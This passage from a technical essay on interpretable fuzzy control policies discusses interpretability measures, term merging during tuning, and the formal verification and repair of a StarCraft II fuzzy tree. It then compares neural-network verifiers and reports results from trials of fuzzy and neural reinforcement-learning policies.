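For someone who wants to explain a single action, the number of rules that fire at once matters more. Researchers also use this count for rules copied from neural policies. If the terms are triangular and at most two per input apply at once, as in the pole controller, up to four rules fire with two inputs and up to 1,024 in a full grid with ten. A chain of nine two-input controllers handles the same ten inputs with at most 36 active rules. Gacto and colleagues list this measure under meaning, but keeping it low limits how much a person has to read, as with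 the other counts.

The measures of meaning mostly concern the membership functions. The terms for an input should cover its whole range, and each curve should reach 1 somewhere. Neighbouring terms should be easy to tell apart, and their degrees should add up to about 1 at every measurement. Rules with similar conditions should have similar conclusions. Other measures compare the curves with those a user originally drew.

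The hardest requirement to measure is that a fuzzy set should match its name. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar call this cointension, meaning that the fuzzy set called "low" should cover roughly the same cases as a person's concept of "low". A formula can show whether two curves overlap, but finding out what an operator means by "low" requires asking the operator.

Gacto and colleagues reported in 2011 that none of the measures of meaning were widely accepted. Only six of the 45 entries in their survey table involve control, and the rest concern classification or the prediction of numbers.

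### How tuning can merge "low" and "medium"

Suppose a controller heats a room whose temperature ranges from 10 to 20 °C. The ideal output falls in a straight line from 10 kilowatts (kW) at 10 °C to zero at 20 °C, and every deviation from that line lowers the reward. An engineer writes two TSK rules: if the temperature is low, heat with 10 kW, and if it is medium, heat with 0 kW. Both terms are Gaussian curves with a width of 5 degrees, "low" centred on 10 °C and "medium" on 20 °C. The output differs from the ideal by up to 1.19 kW, because the weighted average of the two rules' outputs follows an S-shaped curve.

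A tuning algorithm can now move the centres and change the outputs. Let the centres lie $d$ degrees apart, at equal distances from 15 °C, and let the rules output $5+A$ and $5-A$ kW. With width $\sigma$, the controller's output at temperature $x$ is

$$u=5-A\,\tanh\left(\frac{d\,(x-15)}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The function tanh is S-shaped but almost straight near zero. Moving the centres together makes $d$ smaller, which keeps the controller on the straight part. A larger $A$ then restores the slope. In the following table, $A$ is set to make the output exact at 10 and 20 °C.

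| Distance between centres | Output of the "low" rule | Output of the "medium" rule | Largest error | Degrees of "low" and "medium" at 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 11.6 kW | −1.6 kW | 0.54 kW | 1.00 and 0.14 |
| 5 degrees | 15.8 kW | −5.8 kW | 0.15 kW | 0.88 and 0.32 |
| 1 degree | 55.2 kW | −45.2 kW | 0.006 kW | 0.67 and 0.55 |

The controller improves each time the terms move closer together, so a score based on performance alone rewards merging them. The final rules are to heat with 55 kW if the temperature is low and to cool with 45 kW if it is medium. In practice the two outputs largely cancel out and the controller never heats with more than about 10 kW, so someone reading either rule alone would badly misjudge how it behaves.

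With merged curves, editing one rule also no longer affects mainly one temperature range. With the engineer's original curves, lowering the output of the "low" rule by 5 kW reduces the heating by 4.4 kW at 10 °C and 0.6 kW at 20 °C. With the merged curves, the same edit reduces it by 2.7 kW at 10 °C and 2.3 kW at 20 °C.

Some of the standard measures miss this damage entirely.

| Measure | Centres 10 degrees apart | Centres 1 degree apart |
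|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 2 | 2 |
| Conditions per rule | 1 | 1 |
| Every temperature fits some term | yes | yes |
| Each curve reaches 1 within the range | yes | yes |
| Degree of "medium" at the centre of "low" | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Sum of the two degrees (ideally 1) | 1.14 to 1.21 | 1.21 to 1.99 |

A designer who judged readability by the number of rules would rate the two versions equally. Measures of overlap detect the problem. Comparing the curves with the engineer's originals would also reveal it, because each centre has moved 4.5 degrees.

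Real training runs also produce overlapping terms. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) notes that tuning with ANFIS often leaves membership functions that overlap or have irregular shapes, so the words lose their meaning. *FAME* (Gökmen, Güven and Kumbasar, 2025) plots an example from a dataset on abalone shellfish. After unconstrained training, the terms overlapped so heavily that several could have had the same label.

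### Constraints that keep the terms apart

Gökmen and colleagues prevent the overlap by restricting what training can change. Their fuzzy additive model has a separate one-input fuzzy system for each input and adds up the outputs, so every rule has a single condition. In the constrained version, training can't place the centres $c_p$ freely. The distance from each centre to the next is fixed at four times the width $\sigma_p$ of the curves between them:

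$$c_{p+1}=c_p+4\sigma_p$$

At the centre of one term, the membership degree of the next is therefore $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003. At most two terms noticeably apply to any value, and the terms always stay in order.

The constraint reduces accuracy only slightly. Gökmen and colleagues compared both versions on six datasets with ten training runs each. When the terms applied directly to the inputs, the constrained version's average error was larger on every dataset, by 0.6 to 5.3 per cent. On five of the six, this difference was smaller than the spread between runs.

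On one dataset, about Parkinson's disease, a different design choice mattered far more. Letting the model first combine the inputs into weighted sums halved the error of the unconstrained version. But "low" then describes a weighted sum of a patient's measurements, which a doctor would not recognise, so keeping the terms well separated is of limited use. On the other five datasets, combining the inputs changed the error by at most 7 per cent, so there would be little reason to do it.

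Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues build their rules like a decision tree, adding one fuzzy condition at a time. At first "low" is easy to define, since it fits the lowest fifth of the training values fully and fades out by the second fifth. An optional tuning step then moves the curves. It stores each corner of a curve as a distance from the previous corner, alternating between neighbouring terms. These distances can't be negative, so "medium" can reach 1 only where "low" has already fallen to 0. This prevents the two terms from merging as they do in the heating example. But "low" could still shrink to a very narrow range or spread over most of the values, so a reader has to look at the curves to know what it means after tuning.

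On ten classification datasets, the fuzzy method averaged 76.9 per cent accuracy without tuning and 79.7 per cent with it, using about ten rules. Nearly all of the gain came from one dataset, where accuracy rose from 59.9 to 83.7 per cent. Two standard tree-building algorithms were more accurate but needed more rules. CART averaged 81.8 per cent with about 40 rules, and C4.5 averaged 83.6 per cent with about 132. A slower fuzzy method with the same untuned terms reached 81.1 per cent with about 14 rules, so fixed, readable terms don't seem to reduce accuracy much on this kind of data.

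Both papers tested prediction, not control, so the results don't show how much return a controller would lose under the same constraints.

### Do the labels do the explaining?

The AI researcher John Wentworth argues that people often mistake good names for understanding. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, he considers a small causal model in which rain and a sprinkler can both make a pavement wet. The variable names make the model look easy to interpret, but the calculations don't use them and would work identically if random strings replaced them. For Wentworth, interpretability means finding out what the parts of a model correspond to in the world. He thinks this is as hard for a variable labelled "tree" as for a neuron in a neural network, and that the label may only hide the difficulty.

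His argument applies directly to fuzzy rules, and specialists in fuzzy logic accept its premise. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar write that words can in principle be assigned to fuzzy sets arbitrarily, as long as the same word always gets the same set. The merged heating controller is also an example of what Wentworth describes, because its "low" and "medium" name nearly the same thing.

One reply in the comments accepts the point but calls the title too strong. It compares how many parameters a symbolic model and a neural network need to solve the same problem. If the symbolic model needs 5 and the network 5,000, the symbolic model is obviously easier to interpret, even with its labels removed. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable. By this reasoning, the pole controller's fifteen numbers make it easier to interpret than the small neural policy with 4,866, but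 a controller with millions of rules would not have this advantage.

Other commenters argue that researchers would count it as major progress to discover that a neural network was carrying out a known reasoning procedure, whereas someone who builds a model around that procedure knows it from the start. A fuzzy controller has the same structural advantage, since its designer knows that the output is a blend of rules. Another commenter argues that people can interpret a network if they choose the meaning of each part, but not if the meanings are learned in training. That seems right for fuzzy systems too, where tuning separates the words in the rules from their meanings.

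Wentworth's objection is much weaker for inputs that are physical measurements. If someone deleted the word "angle" from the pole controller, they could still trace that input to a sensor on the hinge. Training may have moved the curves that define "upright" and "leaning right", but an engineer can plot them in degrees and judge whether the names still fit.

No sensor measures the intermediate outputs of a fuzzy tree. In *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023) trained a genetic fuzzy tree to control a small force in the video game StarCraft 2. The force includes a tank whose shots can hurt friendly soldiers near the target. One small controller rates "shot effectiveness" from the damage to nearby enemies and the target's health. Another rates "shot safety" from the damage to friendly units and the health of the weakest one. A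 third combines the two ratings into a bid, and the tank fires at the target with the highest bid if that bid exceeds 50 per cent.

The training score rewarded surviving soldiers, friendly health, damage to the enemy and speed. As in LETHA, it did not measure whether intermediate values matched their labels, such as "shot safety". Training could have inverted that scale, giving dangerous shots a high rating, and reversed the third controller's curves and rules to match. The tank would then fire the same shots and earn the same score.

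A person can still check the label. The "shot safety" controller has 25 rules and two inputs with clear meanings, so a designer can plot its output and see whether safety falls as the damage to friendly units rises. Controllers further up a tree take intermediate ratings as inputs, and the designer has to check those ratings first. This is practical for a tree of three controllers but becomes laborious for a program as large as ALPHA.

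Ernest, Arnett and Phillips also generate explanations from the labels. For instance, the program can report that a soldier's bid to attack an enemy is very high because the enemy's health is very low and no one else is attacking it. The simplest version of the method names only the best-fitting term for each input. If both inputs lie halfway between two terms, four rules fire equally strongly but the explanation mentions only one, so it is easy to understand but leaves out most of the calculation.

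### Studies with people

None of these measures tests whether anyone understands a controller. For Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, the most important reason to choose interpretable fuzzy models is that they can convince users the model is reliable. Experiments are needed to test whether readable rules do convince people, and whether they do so only when the model is reliable.

*Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* (Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez, 2009) used a web poll to evaluate the most common measures of readability. The answers varied enormously, although some groups of users had similar views. The paper concludes that no single numerical index will be widely accepted and that a good one has to adapt to the problem and the user. An operator on duty and an engineer looking for a fault may well need different things from the same rule base. However, a poll records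 only which systems people consider readable, and someone who finds a rule perfectly clear can still predict the wrong action from it.

Ernest, Kunkel and Arnett (2020) studied how transparency affects developers' work on AI systems based on fuzzy trees in *An Investigation into the Impact of System Transparency on Work Flows*. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips cite this study to support their claim that starting from a structure designed by experts often shortens development and makes the system easier to understand. This is plausible, since a developer who knows what each small controller is for knows where to look when something goes wrong. However, the claim comes from people who build such systems and know them well, so it is weak evidence about how easily an operator seeing the rules for the first time would understand them.

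There seem to be no published experiments that compare how well people can predict the actions of a fuzzy control policy and a neural policy, find faults in them, or decide when to trust them. Such an experiment would not be difficult to set up. Participants could see a rule base and a state, predict the action, and then look for a rule that the experimenters had altered. Giving some participants the rules before tuning and others the rules after tuning would show how much the damage to the terms matters in practice.

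The closest evidence concerns ordinary decision trees. In one experiment, trees that approximated a black-box AI's behaviour helped participants learn about the AI, and the benefit lasted after the experimenters took the trees away. Deeper trees made the AI's performance easier for participants to interpret and increased their trust in it, even though deeper trees score as less readable on a complexity measure. Deeper trees probably helped, despite the extra reading, because they can imitate the black box more closely. Adding rules to a fuzzy controller would change the policy itself, rather than improve an approximation of it.

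## Formal verification and repair of a fuzzy tree

An engineer can change a fuzzy controller's behaviour by rewriting a single rule. In the pole controller, lowering one rule's conclusion from +10 to +8 N reduced the force from 2.6 to 1.96 N, and the force stayed the same in every state where that rule does not fire. But even such a local edit can violate a specification, which is a precise statement of what the controller must always or never do.

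Suppose the pole controller must push right with at least 3 N whenever the pole leans 5 to 10 degrees right and is either still or drifting left at no more than 1 degree per second. This range contains infinitely many states, but it is enough to calculate the force at its four corners. With triangular terms and "and" computed as a product, the force between neighbouring peaks changes linearly when only one of the two measurements changes, so the smallest force in the range must occur at a corner.

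| Angle | Turning speed | Force with the +10 N rule | Force with the +8 N rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° right | still | 5.0 N | 4.0 N |
| 10° right | still | 10.0 N | 8.0 N |
| 5° right | 1° per second left | 3.5 N | 2.7 N |
| 10° right | 1° per second left | 8.0 N | 6.4 N |

The original controller meets the specification over the whole range. The edited controller violates it, and the third row is a counterexample. An engineer who reduced the push because it seemed too strong at 4 degrees would have made it too weak at 5.

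In a fuzzy tree, an edit to an early controller also changes everything computed from its output. If a designer lowers one rule's conclusion in the StarCraft II tank's "shot safety" controller, the safety rating changes only where that rule fires. But the new rating can make different rules fire in the controller that computes the tank's bid. The tank shoots at the target with the highest bid, and only if that bid exceeds 50 per cent, so a small change in one rating can switch its target or stop it from shooting. A person can trace these effects through three controllers, but would struggle to do so for every possible input.

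### A small battle in StarCraft II

*Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* (Ernest, Arnett and Phillips, 2023) describes the training, formal verification and repair of a fuzzy tree. The study covers one kind of fight in StarCraft II, a game in which players command armies in real time. The player has six marines, one siege tank and one medivac, an aircraft that heals marines using a limited supply of energy. The enemy has 16 zerglings, fast insect-like aliens that attack at close quarters. The tank stays in one place and cannot hit anything very near it. When the game's built-in controls run both sides, the player's troops lose, with at least seven zerglings surviving on average. According to the paper, a skilled human can win, but with notable losses.

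Six small Mamdani controllers with two inputs each command the player's side. By the paper's count, they have 150 rules in total.

| Controller | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Marine movement | own health, incoming damage | direction relative to the enemy |
| Marine firing | target's health, marines already assigned to it | bid for the target |
| Medivac healing | marine's health, incoming damage | bid for healing that marine |
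| Shot effectiveness | damage to enemies near the target, target's health | rating |
| Shot safety | damage to friendly units, health of the weakest one | rating |
| Tank firing | shot effectiveness, shot safety | bid for the target |

Each marine fires at the target with the highest bid, and the medivac heals the marine with the highest bid. Only the tank has a threshold below which it does nothing. The designers chose this structure and the number of terms, and a genetic algorithm searched for the membership functions and rules. It scored each candidate by

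$$\text{score}=25M+H_{\text{friendly}}-H_{\text{enemy}}-\frac{T}{100}$$

where $M$ is the number of surviving marines, the two $H$ terms are the remaining health of each side, and $T$ is the number of time steps. (The paper's text gives the bonus per marine as 50, but its formula and its reported scores use 25.)

The algorithm trained 60 candidates per generation for 50 generations. Because chance affects the fights, each candidate fought three times and only its worst score counted, for a total of 9,000 fights. The best candidate killed all 16 zerglings and scored 389.49, with 100 points for four surviving marines, 292 for remaining health and a deduction of 2.51 for time. The paper calls this performance probably superhuman but notes that the program gives more than 70 commands per second, which no person could match. Part of its success may therefore come from speed rather than good decisions.

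### Four specifications

The designers wrote four specifications from their own knowledge of the game:

- **Healing:** if a marine's health is very high and nobody is attacking it, the bid to heal it must be very low.
- **Shared targets:** if another marine has already bid to attack a target whose health is very low, further bids on that target must be very low.
- **Wounded marines:** if a tank shot would injure friendly units and the weakest of them has between very low and low health, fire only if the shot would do very high damage to the enemy.
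- **No friendly fire:** never fire a shot that would injure a friendly unit.

A verification tool needs numbers in place of these words, and the designers took them from the peaks of the membership functions. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, the healing specification becomes

$$\square\big((\text{MarineHealth}>0.75)\land(\text{DamageRate}=0)\rightarrow(\text{HealBid}<0.25)\big)$$

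The square means "at every time step", $\land$ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The formula has sharp limits where the controller has gradual ones. It covers a marine with health 0.76 but not one with 0.75, although the controller treats the two almost identically.

The formula also guarantees slightly less than intended. It limits the bid, but the medivac heals whichever marine has the highest bid, even if every bid is very low. Similarly, two marines may still shoot at the same dying zergling if no other target has a higher bid. The tank's specifications are stronger because they keep the bid below 0.50, the level the tank needs to fire.

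The specification on wounded marines applies when friendly damage is above 0, lowest health is between 0.15 and 0.40, and shot effectiveness is below 0.75. Shot effectiveness is an intermediate rating inside the tree, so the designers could write the specification using one of the controller's own concepts. If training had changed what the rating means, a tool could still prove the formula, but the proof would no longer support the specification's English description.

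### How the tools search for a counterexample

The study used Z3, a solver from Microsoft, and JKind, a model checker (a program that checks whether a system can ever violate a specification). To check the healing specification, a tool starts with formulas that describe the controller and adds formulas that describe a violation, which is a healing bid of 0.25 or more when health is above 0.75 and there is no incoming damage. Any combination of values that satisfies all the formulas is a counterexample. If the tool can show that none exists, the specification holds for every possible input, including inputs that never came up in training. Simulated fights can reveal violations, but they cannot show that there are none.

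Z3 works with logical formulas combined with arithmetic, because there are infinitely many values and trying them one by one would never end. Microsoft Research's *The inner magic behind the Z3 theorem prover* explains that such solvers combine two older methods. One assigns values to variables step by step and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. The other derives new facts from known ones. The combined method turns each contradiction into a new fact that excludes a class of similar attempts. For example, if the solver finds that the healing bid cannot reach 0.25 while a particular pair of rules fires, it can exclude every state in which only those two rules fire.

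JKind uses solvers such as Z3 to examine systems that change over time. *The JKind Model Checker* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2017) describes several search methods that run in parallel. One checks whether the specification can fail within one step, then two, then three, so the first counterexample it finds is the shortest. Another, k-induction, tries to prove that the specification never fails by showing that there is no violation in the first $k$ steps, and that any $k$ steps without a violation lead to another step without one. *PKind* (Kahsai and Tinelli, 2011) points out that a counterexample to the second part does not refute the specification, because it may start from a state the system never reaches.

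Time makes little difference in verifying the StarCraft II controllers, because their bids depend only on the current inputs and the check allows those inputs to take any value. If a violation is possible, it can therefore happen in the first step.

A bigger concern is that JKind works with linear arithmetic, meaning sums and multiplication by constants, but a Mamdani controller is not linear. Clipping a triangle of base $b$ and height 1 at firing strength $w$ leaves an area of $b(w-w^2/2)$, which is quadratic in $w$, and calculating the centre of gravity requires a division. The study does not explain how its software translates these operations for JKind. If the translation simplifies them, the proof applies to the simplified controller, and the designers would have to show separately that the real one stays close enough to it.

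After JKind proves a specification, it can list a small set of the model's equations sufficient for the proof. If a designer wrote each fuzzy rule as a separate equation, this list would show which rules the guarantee depends on. An engineer could then edit any other rule without checking that specification again. The StarCraft II study does not report such lists, although they would be useful for a controller that people are supposed to edit by hand.

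### The violations and their repairs

The trained controller met one of the four specifications and violated three.

| Specification | Result after training | Repair | Outcome of a test fight after the check or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healing | bid of 0.30, limit 0.25 | change one rule's conclusion | both marines survive instead of one |
| Shared targets | proved | none needed | two marines defeat six wounded zerglings |
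| Wounded marines | bid of 0.55, limit 0.50 | lower the "shot safety" output terms | one marine survives instead of none |
| No friendly fire | same counterexample | tune the tank's controllers by hand | all marines die and the mission fails |

The counterexample for healing was a marine in perfect health that nobody was attacking. The cause was easy to find because only one rule fires at these extreme values, and its conclusion was a "low" healing bid. The designers changed "low" to "very low".

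They then built a test fight with two wounded marines and two zerglings. Before the repair, the medivac healed the less badly wounded marine first, and the other one died. After the repair, it healed the more badly wounded one first, and both survived. Checking the tree against the specification had revealed a wasteful behavior that remained after 9,000 training fights.

The counterexample for wounded marines involved all three of the tank's controllers, and changing any one of them could probably have fixed it. The shot would have injured a marine with health 0.25. The tree rated the shot's effectiveness and safety at 0.5 each and produced a bid of 0.55, slightly above the limit. The designers chose to lower the output terms of the "shot safety" controller across the board, because this kept the labels and rules sensible. This change is much broader than rewriting one conclusion and can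 lower the safety rating of many shots, including some that the specification does not cover, so the tank may hold its fire more often than it has to.

The test fight for this repair had one tank, two marines and six zerglings. Before the repair, the tank killed the last zergling along with a wounded marine who was about to defeat the zergling. After the repair, the tank held its fire and the marine won. Earlier in the fight, both versions of the tank killed the other marine, who was close to death and surrounded by zerglings. The specification's protection starts at a health of 0.15, and his was lower. The repaired controller satisfies the specification in every possible state, but it can still shoot the weakest marines because the specification doesn't protect them.

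### The cost of forbidding all friendly fire

The specification against friendly fire has no such gap. The designers adjusted the tank's controllers by hand until JKind proved that the firing bid stays below 0.50 whenever a shot would injure a friendly unit. In the test fight, the zerglings crowded around a marine and the tank did not fire, although this was its best opportunity. The zerglings killed both marines and moved on to the tank, which cannot hit enemies that close.

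Ernest, Arnett and Phillips compare this with speed limits. A driving program rewarded only for short journeys and low fuel use would probably break the law in some situations. Obeying the law would make the program slower, but nobody could use it otherwise.

One lost fight does not show how much the specification lowers the return. The designers built this fight to show the problem, and the paper gives no scores for the repaired controllers in the original battle against 16 zerglings. They also changed only the tank, while the marines kept behaviour that had developed alongside a tank that would shoot near them. If the genetic algorithm had trained the whole tree with friendly fire forbidden, the marines might have learned to keep away from the tank's targets. The paper describes in general terms how designers can add counterexamples to the training score as penalties, but in this study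 they made the repairs by hand. The loss therefore reflects both the specification and the lack of retraining.

A neural policy that met the same specification would also have to hold fire in that situation. The drawback comes from the specification, so it doesn't count against fuzzy controllers in particular.

### More rules or fewer

The study also trained two larger versions of the controller in the same way. One replaced the tank's three small controllers, which have a total of 75 rules, with a single four-input controller of 625 rules. The other used a single controller for the whole system, with ten inputs and four outputs. With five terms per input, it would have needed 39,062,500 rules, too many for the computer's 32 gigabytes of memory, so the designers used four terms per input, which reduced the number to 4,194,304.

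The largest version did much worse than the 150-rule tree. It improved during training, but the genetic algorithm tried at most 3,000 candidates, far too few to find good conclusions for four million rules.

The version with a 625-rule tank controller trailed the original 150-rule tree for most of the training but ended slightly ahead. This fits the theory that splitting a controller into a tree can lower the best achievable performance while making good performance easier to find. But the study trained each version only once, and chance affects both the genetic algorithm and the fights, so a second run could reverse such a small difference. The designers continued with the original because they expected the larger version to be harder to verify and explain, though they report no measurements of how hard either version was to verify or explain.

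### What the proofs leave out

All four proofs concern the controller, not the game. The tank's controller receives a number for the damage a shot would do to friendly units, and one proof shows that the tank holds its fire when this number is above zero. If the program that calculates the number omits a marine, the tank can still injure him. The proofs also cannot guarantee that any marine survives, because they do not model the game. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips suggest adding movement, damage and firing delays to the model so that a tool could prove, for example, a minimum number of survivors, but they expect this to be much harder.

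The paper discloses that all three authors worked for Thales, which sells the two programs they used, one for fuzzy logic and one for the genetic algorithm. Thales' *Genetic Fuzzy Tree AI toolkit for critical decisions* advertises interpretability and formal verifiability, the two properties the study set out to demonstrate. The company does not share the software or the trained controller openly, so outside researchers cannot repeat the proofs on the same system.

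The study did not train a neural policy for comparison either. It states that a future comparison with common RL methods would be purely about performance, because those methods lack explainability and formal verifiability. However, many neural networks can now be formally verified.

### How neural-network verifiers work

A specification for a network has the same form as those for the tank. *Prophecy* (2025) describes such a specification as a statement that for all inputs satisfying a condition $A$, the output satisfies a condition $B$. Verifying a network is difficult because it has no small set of rules to check.

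Many networks use units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Each unit therefore has two cases, and the network is linear once the case of every unit is known. If the small neural policy with 4,866 weights used ReLUs, its 128 hidden units could have up to $2^{128}$ combinations of cases, or about $3\times10^{38}$, which is too many for any computer to check one by one.

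Verifiers avoid this by calculating bounds. Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 2, two hidden units, and the output

$$y=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$$

The specification is that $y$ is never negative. The first unit's value is between 0 and 2 and the second unit's is between 0 and 1, so $y$ must be between −1 and 2. These bounds don't prove the specification because they don't account for both units depending on the same $x$. The verifier then splits the range of $x$ in half. For $x$ from 0 to 1, the second unit is always zero and $y$ is between 0 and 1. For $x$ from 1 to 2, the first unit is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so $y$ is again at least 0, which proves the specification for every input.

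This method is called branch and bound. The best tools use tighter bounds than these simple intervals, split the units' cases as well as the input ranges, and process many parts in parallel on graphics processors.

### What the verifiers can handle

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 24 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 specifications and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

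| Problem set | Parameters per network | Decided by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Image recognition (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image recognition with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

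ACAS Xu is the closest match to the StarCraft II tree. Its networks take five measurements describing the situation of two aircraft and advise a pilot how to turn, so an engineer can write specifications about physical quantities. When researchers first checked these networks, some problems took days and others did not finish. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 problems within the limit of just under two minutes per problem, and the winning tool often needed about two seconds. The networks have more than twice as many parameters as the small neural policy with 4,866 weights, so a policy of that size can probably be verified too.

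A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the small transformers, but the winner decided all of its problems. Those problems involve checking whether limited changes to the pixels can change the network's classification, which is much narrower than checking whether a controller behaves safely in every state. The transformers are harder because they contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the set's designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples, so false proofs would be difficult to detect.

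Some of these proofs also cover the system being controlled, which the StarCraft II study left out. The drone problems combine a neural controller with a model of how the drone moves, and the task is to determine whether the controller is stable over parts of a given region. Two tools decided all 80 problems. The drone model is itself a small neural network that approximates the real physics, so the guarantee holds only as far as the model is accurate. The safety certificates also cover a control policy together with the system it controls, for tasks with two to six state variables. A separate competition deals only with controllers combined with the systems they control. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools applied to 12 such problems.

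Eight of the 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. Rounding is part of the problem, because many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic while the network itself runs with limited precision. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other programs can check. Fuzzy controllers have the same problem in principle, since their guarantees also depend on the solver and on an accurate translation.

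Ernest, Arnett and Phillips describe formal methods as costly and hard to implement, but this may be changing. In two months, two researchers at Stony Brook University used an AI coding tool to build the competition's runner-up, which decided 3,108 problems.

A fuzzy tree still makes some specifications easier to write because it contains named ratings such as "shot effectiveness". *Prophecy* searches a trained network for something comparable, patterns of activity in an intermediate layer that guarantee a property of the output. A tool then has to prove only that the specification's input condition leads to the pattern, which involves a smaller part of the network. But these patterns have no names and are available only after training, whereas a tree's designers choose its ratings at the start.

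### Repairing a network

A counterexample in a network shows an engineer which input produces the wrong output but not which weight to change. For example, suppose the network with two hidden units outputs 1 at $x=2$ but should output 0.8. Lowering the first unit's weight from 1 to 0.9 corrects this, but it also changes the output for every other positive $x$. In a large network, such side effects may break specifications that held before. Retraining with the counterexample has the same drawback. By contrast, an edit to the pole controller changes the output only between the neighbouring peaks.

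Researchers can limit where the repair of a neural controller applies. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a neural controller that has a barrier certificate, a function that is zero or negative in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state. The function must also satisfy a condition that prevents it from becoming positive as the system moves, so the system can never reach an unsafe state. If a new obstacle appears after deployment, the certificate does not cover it.

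The method draws a box around the obstacle and leaves the original policy and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, it first tries to repair only the certificate. If that fails, it adjusts the policy and certificate together, and as a last resort it retrains both. It then checks that the system remains safe when it enters or leaves the box. If the policy had to change, the result is in effect an if-then rule that chooses between two networks based on the state.

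The method succeeded in every test, across four control tasks and five new obstacles, and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded, the local method was 17.3 times faster. The repaired controllers collected 16.2 per cent less reward than the originals on average, though part of this loss may be unavoidable because a detour around an obstacle takes longer. These repairs dealt with new obstacles rather than counterexamples to an existing specification, so they are not directly comparable with the change from "low" to "very low" in the medivac's rule. That change needed no retraining, but the StarCraft II study does not report how long any of its repairs took.

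## Fuzzy and neural policies trained on the same task

The most direct way to measure how much readable rules reduce performance is to train a fuzzy policy and a neural policy on the same task, with the same data and training method, and compare their returns. Few experiments do all of this. On small tasks such as balancing a pole, fuzzy policies with two to six rules have done about as well as neural ones, and sometimes better. On tasks with camera images, fuzzy systems have mostly done about as well too, but only with a neural network processing the image first, so the rules' conditions no longer refer to anything a person can name.

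### A particle swarm that tunes the rules

Hein and Runkler, whose cart-pole study at Siemens supplied several earlier examples, had already worked on industrial plants where learning by trial and error would be unsafe. *Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Hein, Hentschel and colleagues, 2017) starts with a batch of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. Neural networks learn from this batch to predict how each measurement will change and what reward will follow. Together the networks form a world model, which simulates the plant so that policies can be tested without running them on it. The method produces readable rules, but it relies on a world model that is not itself readable.

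A particle swarm then searches for the rules. Each particle is a list of numbers describing a complete controller with the output

$$u=\tanh\left(\alpha\,\frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

This is a TSK controller with constant conclusions $z_i$, whose output the tanh function keeps between −1 and 1. With $D$ inputs and $C$ rules, the list contains $(2D+1)C+1$ numbers: a centre and a width for every input in every rule, one conclusion per rule, and the slope $\alpha$. In each round the algorithm runs every controller in the world model, records its return, and moves its list $x$ as follows:

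$$v\leftarrow \omega v+c_1r_1(y-x)+c_2r_2(\hat y-x),\qquad x\leftarrow x+v$$

Here $y$ is the best list this particle has found so far, $\hat y$ is the best that it or its neighbours have found, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and $\omega$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The term $\omega v$ keeps some of the particle's previous motion.

Because left and right are interchangeable in pole balancing, the second of two rules can mirror the first, which reduces the list from 19 numbers to ten. The swarm had 100 particles and ran for 1,000 rounds, testing each controller from 1,000 starting states for 100 steps. That comes to about ten billion simulated steps, so the method uses more computing time to reduce the amount of real data it needs.

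For comparison, the study trained neural policies with neural fitted Q iteration (NFQ), an algorithm from 2005. A small network estimates the future reward of each available action, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. NFQ learned directly from the recorded transitions, and the study used the world model only to select the best of the 1,000 versions each training run produced.

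The policies were trained on three tasks. In "mountain car", an underpowered car has to back up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the other. The second task is balancing the pole, and in the third, "swing-up", the pole can start at any angle, even hanging down. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the return across ten training runs.

| Task | Transitions | Fuzzy policy | Neural policy | Return that counts as success |
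|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 2 rules | 1,000 | −42.0 ± 0.01 | −44.9 ± 1.3 | −43 |
| | 10,000 | −42.7 ± 0.5 | −45.7 ± 2.9 | |
| | 100,000 | −41.9 ± 0.1 | −43.3 ± 1.2 | |
| Balancing, 2 rules | 1,000 | −14.6 ± 5.3 | −1.8 ± 0.5 | −1.5 |
| | 10,000 | −3.3 ± 0.02 | −1.2 ± 0.2 | |
| | 100,000 | −1.3 ± 0.001 | −2.0 ± 0.2 | |
| Swing-up, 4 rules | 1,000 | −156.5 ± 2.3 | −156.4 ± 1.6 | −50 |
| | 10,000 | −53.8 ± 12.0 | −153.6 ± 6.7 | |
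| | 100,000 | −53.2 ± 11.2 | −152.7 ± 2.3 | |

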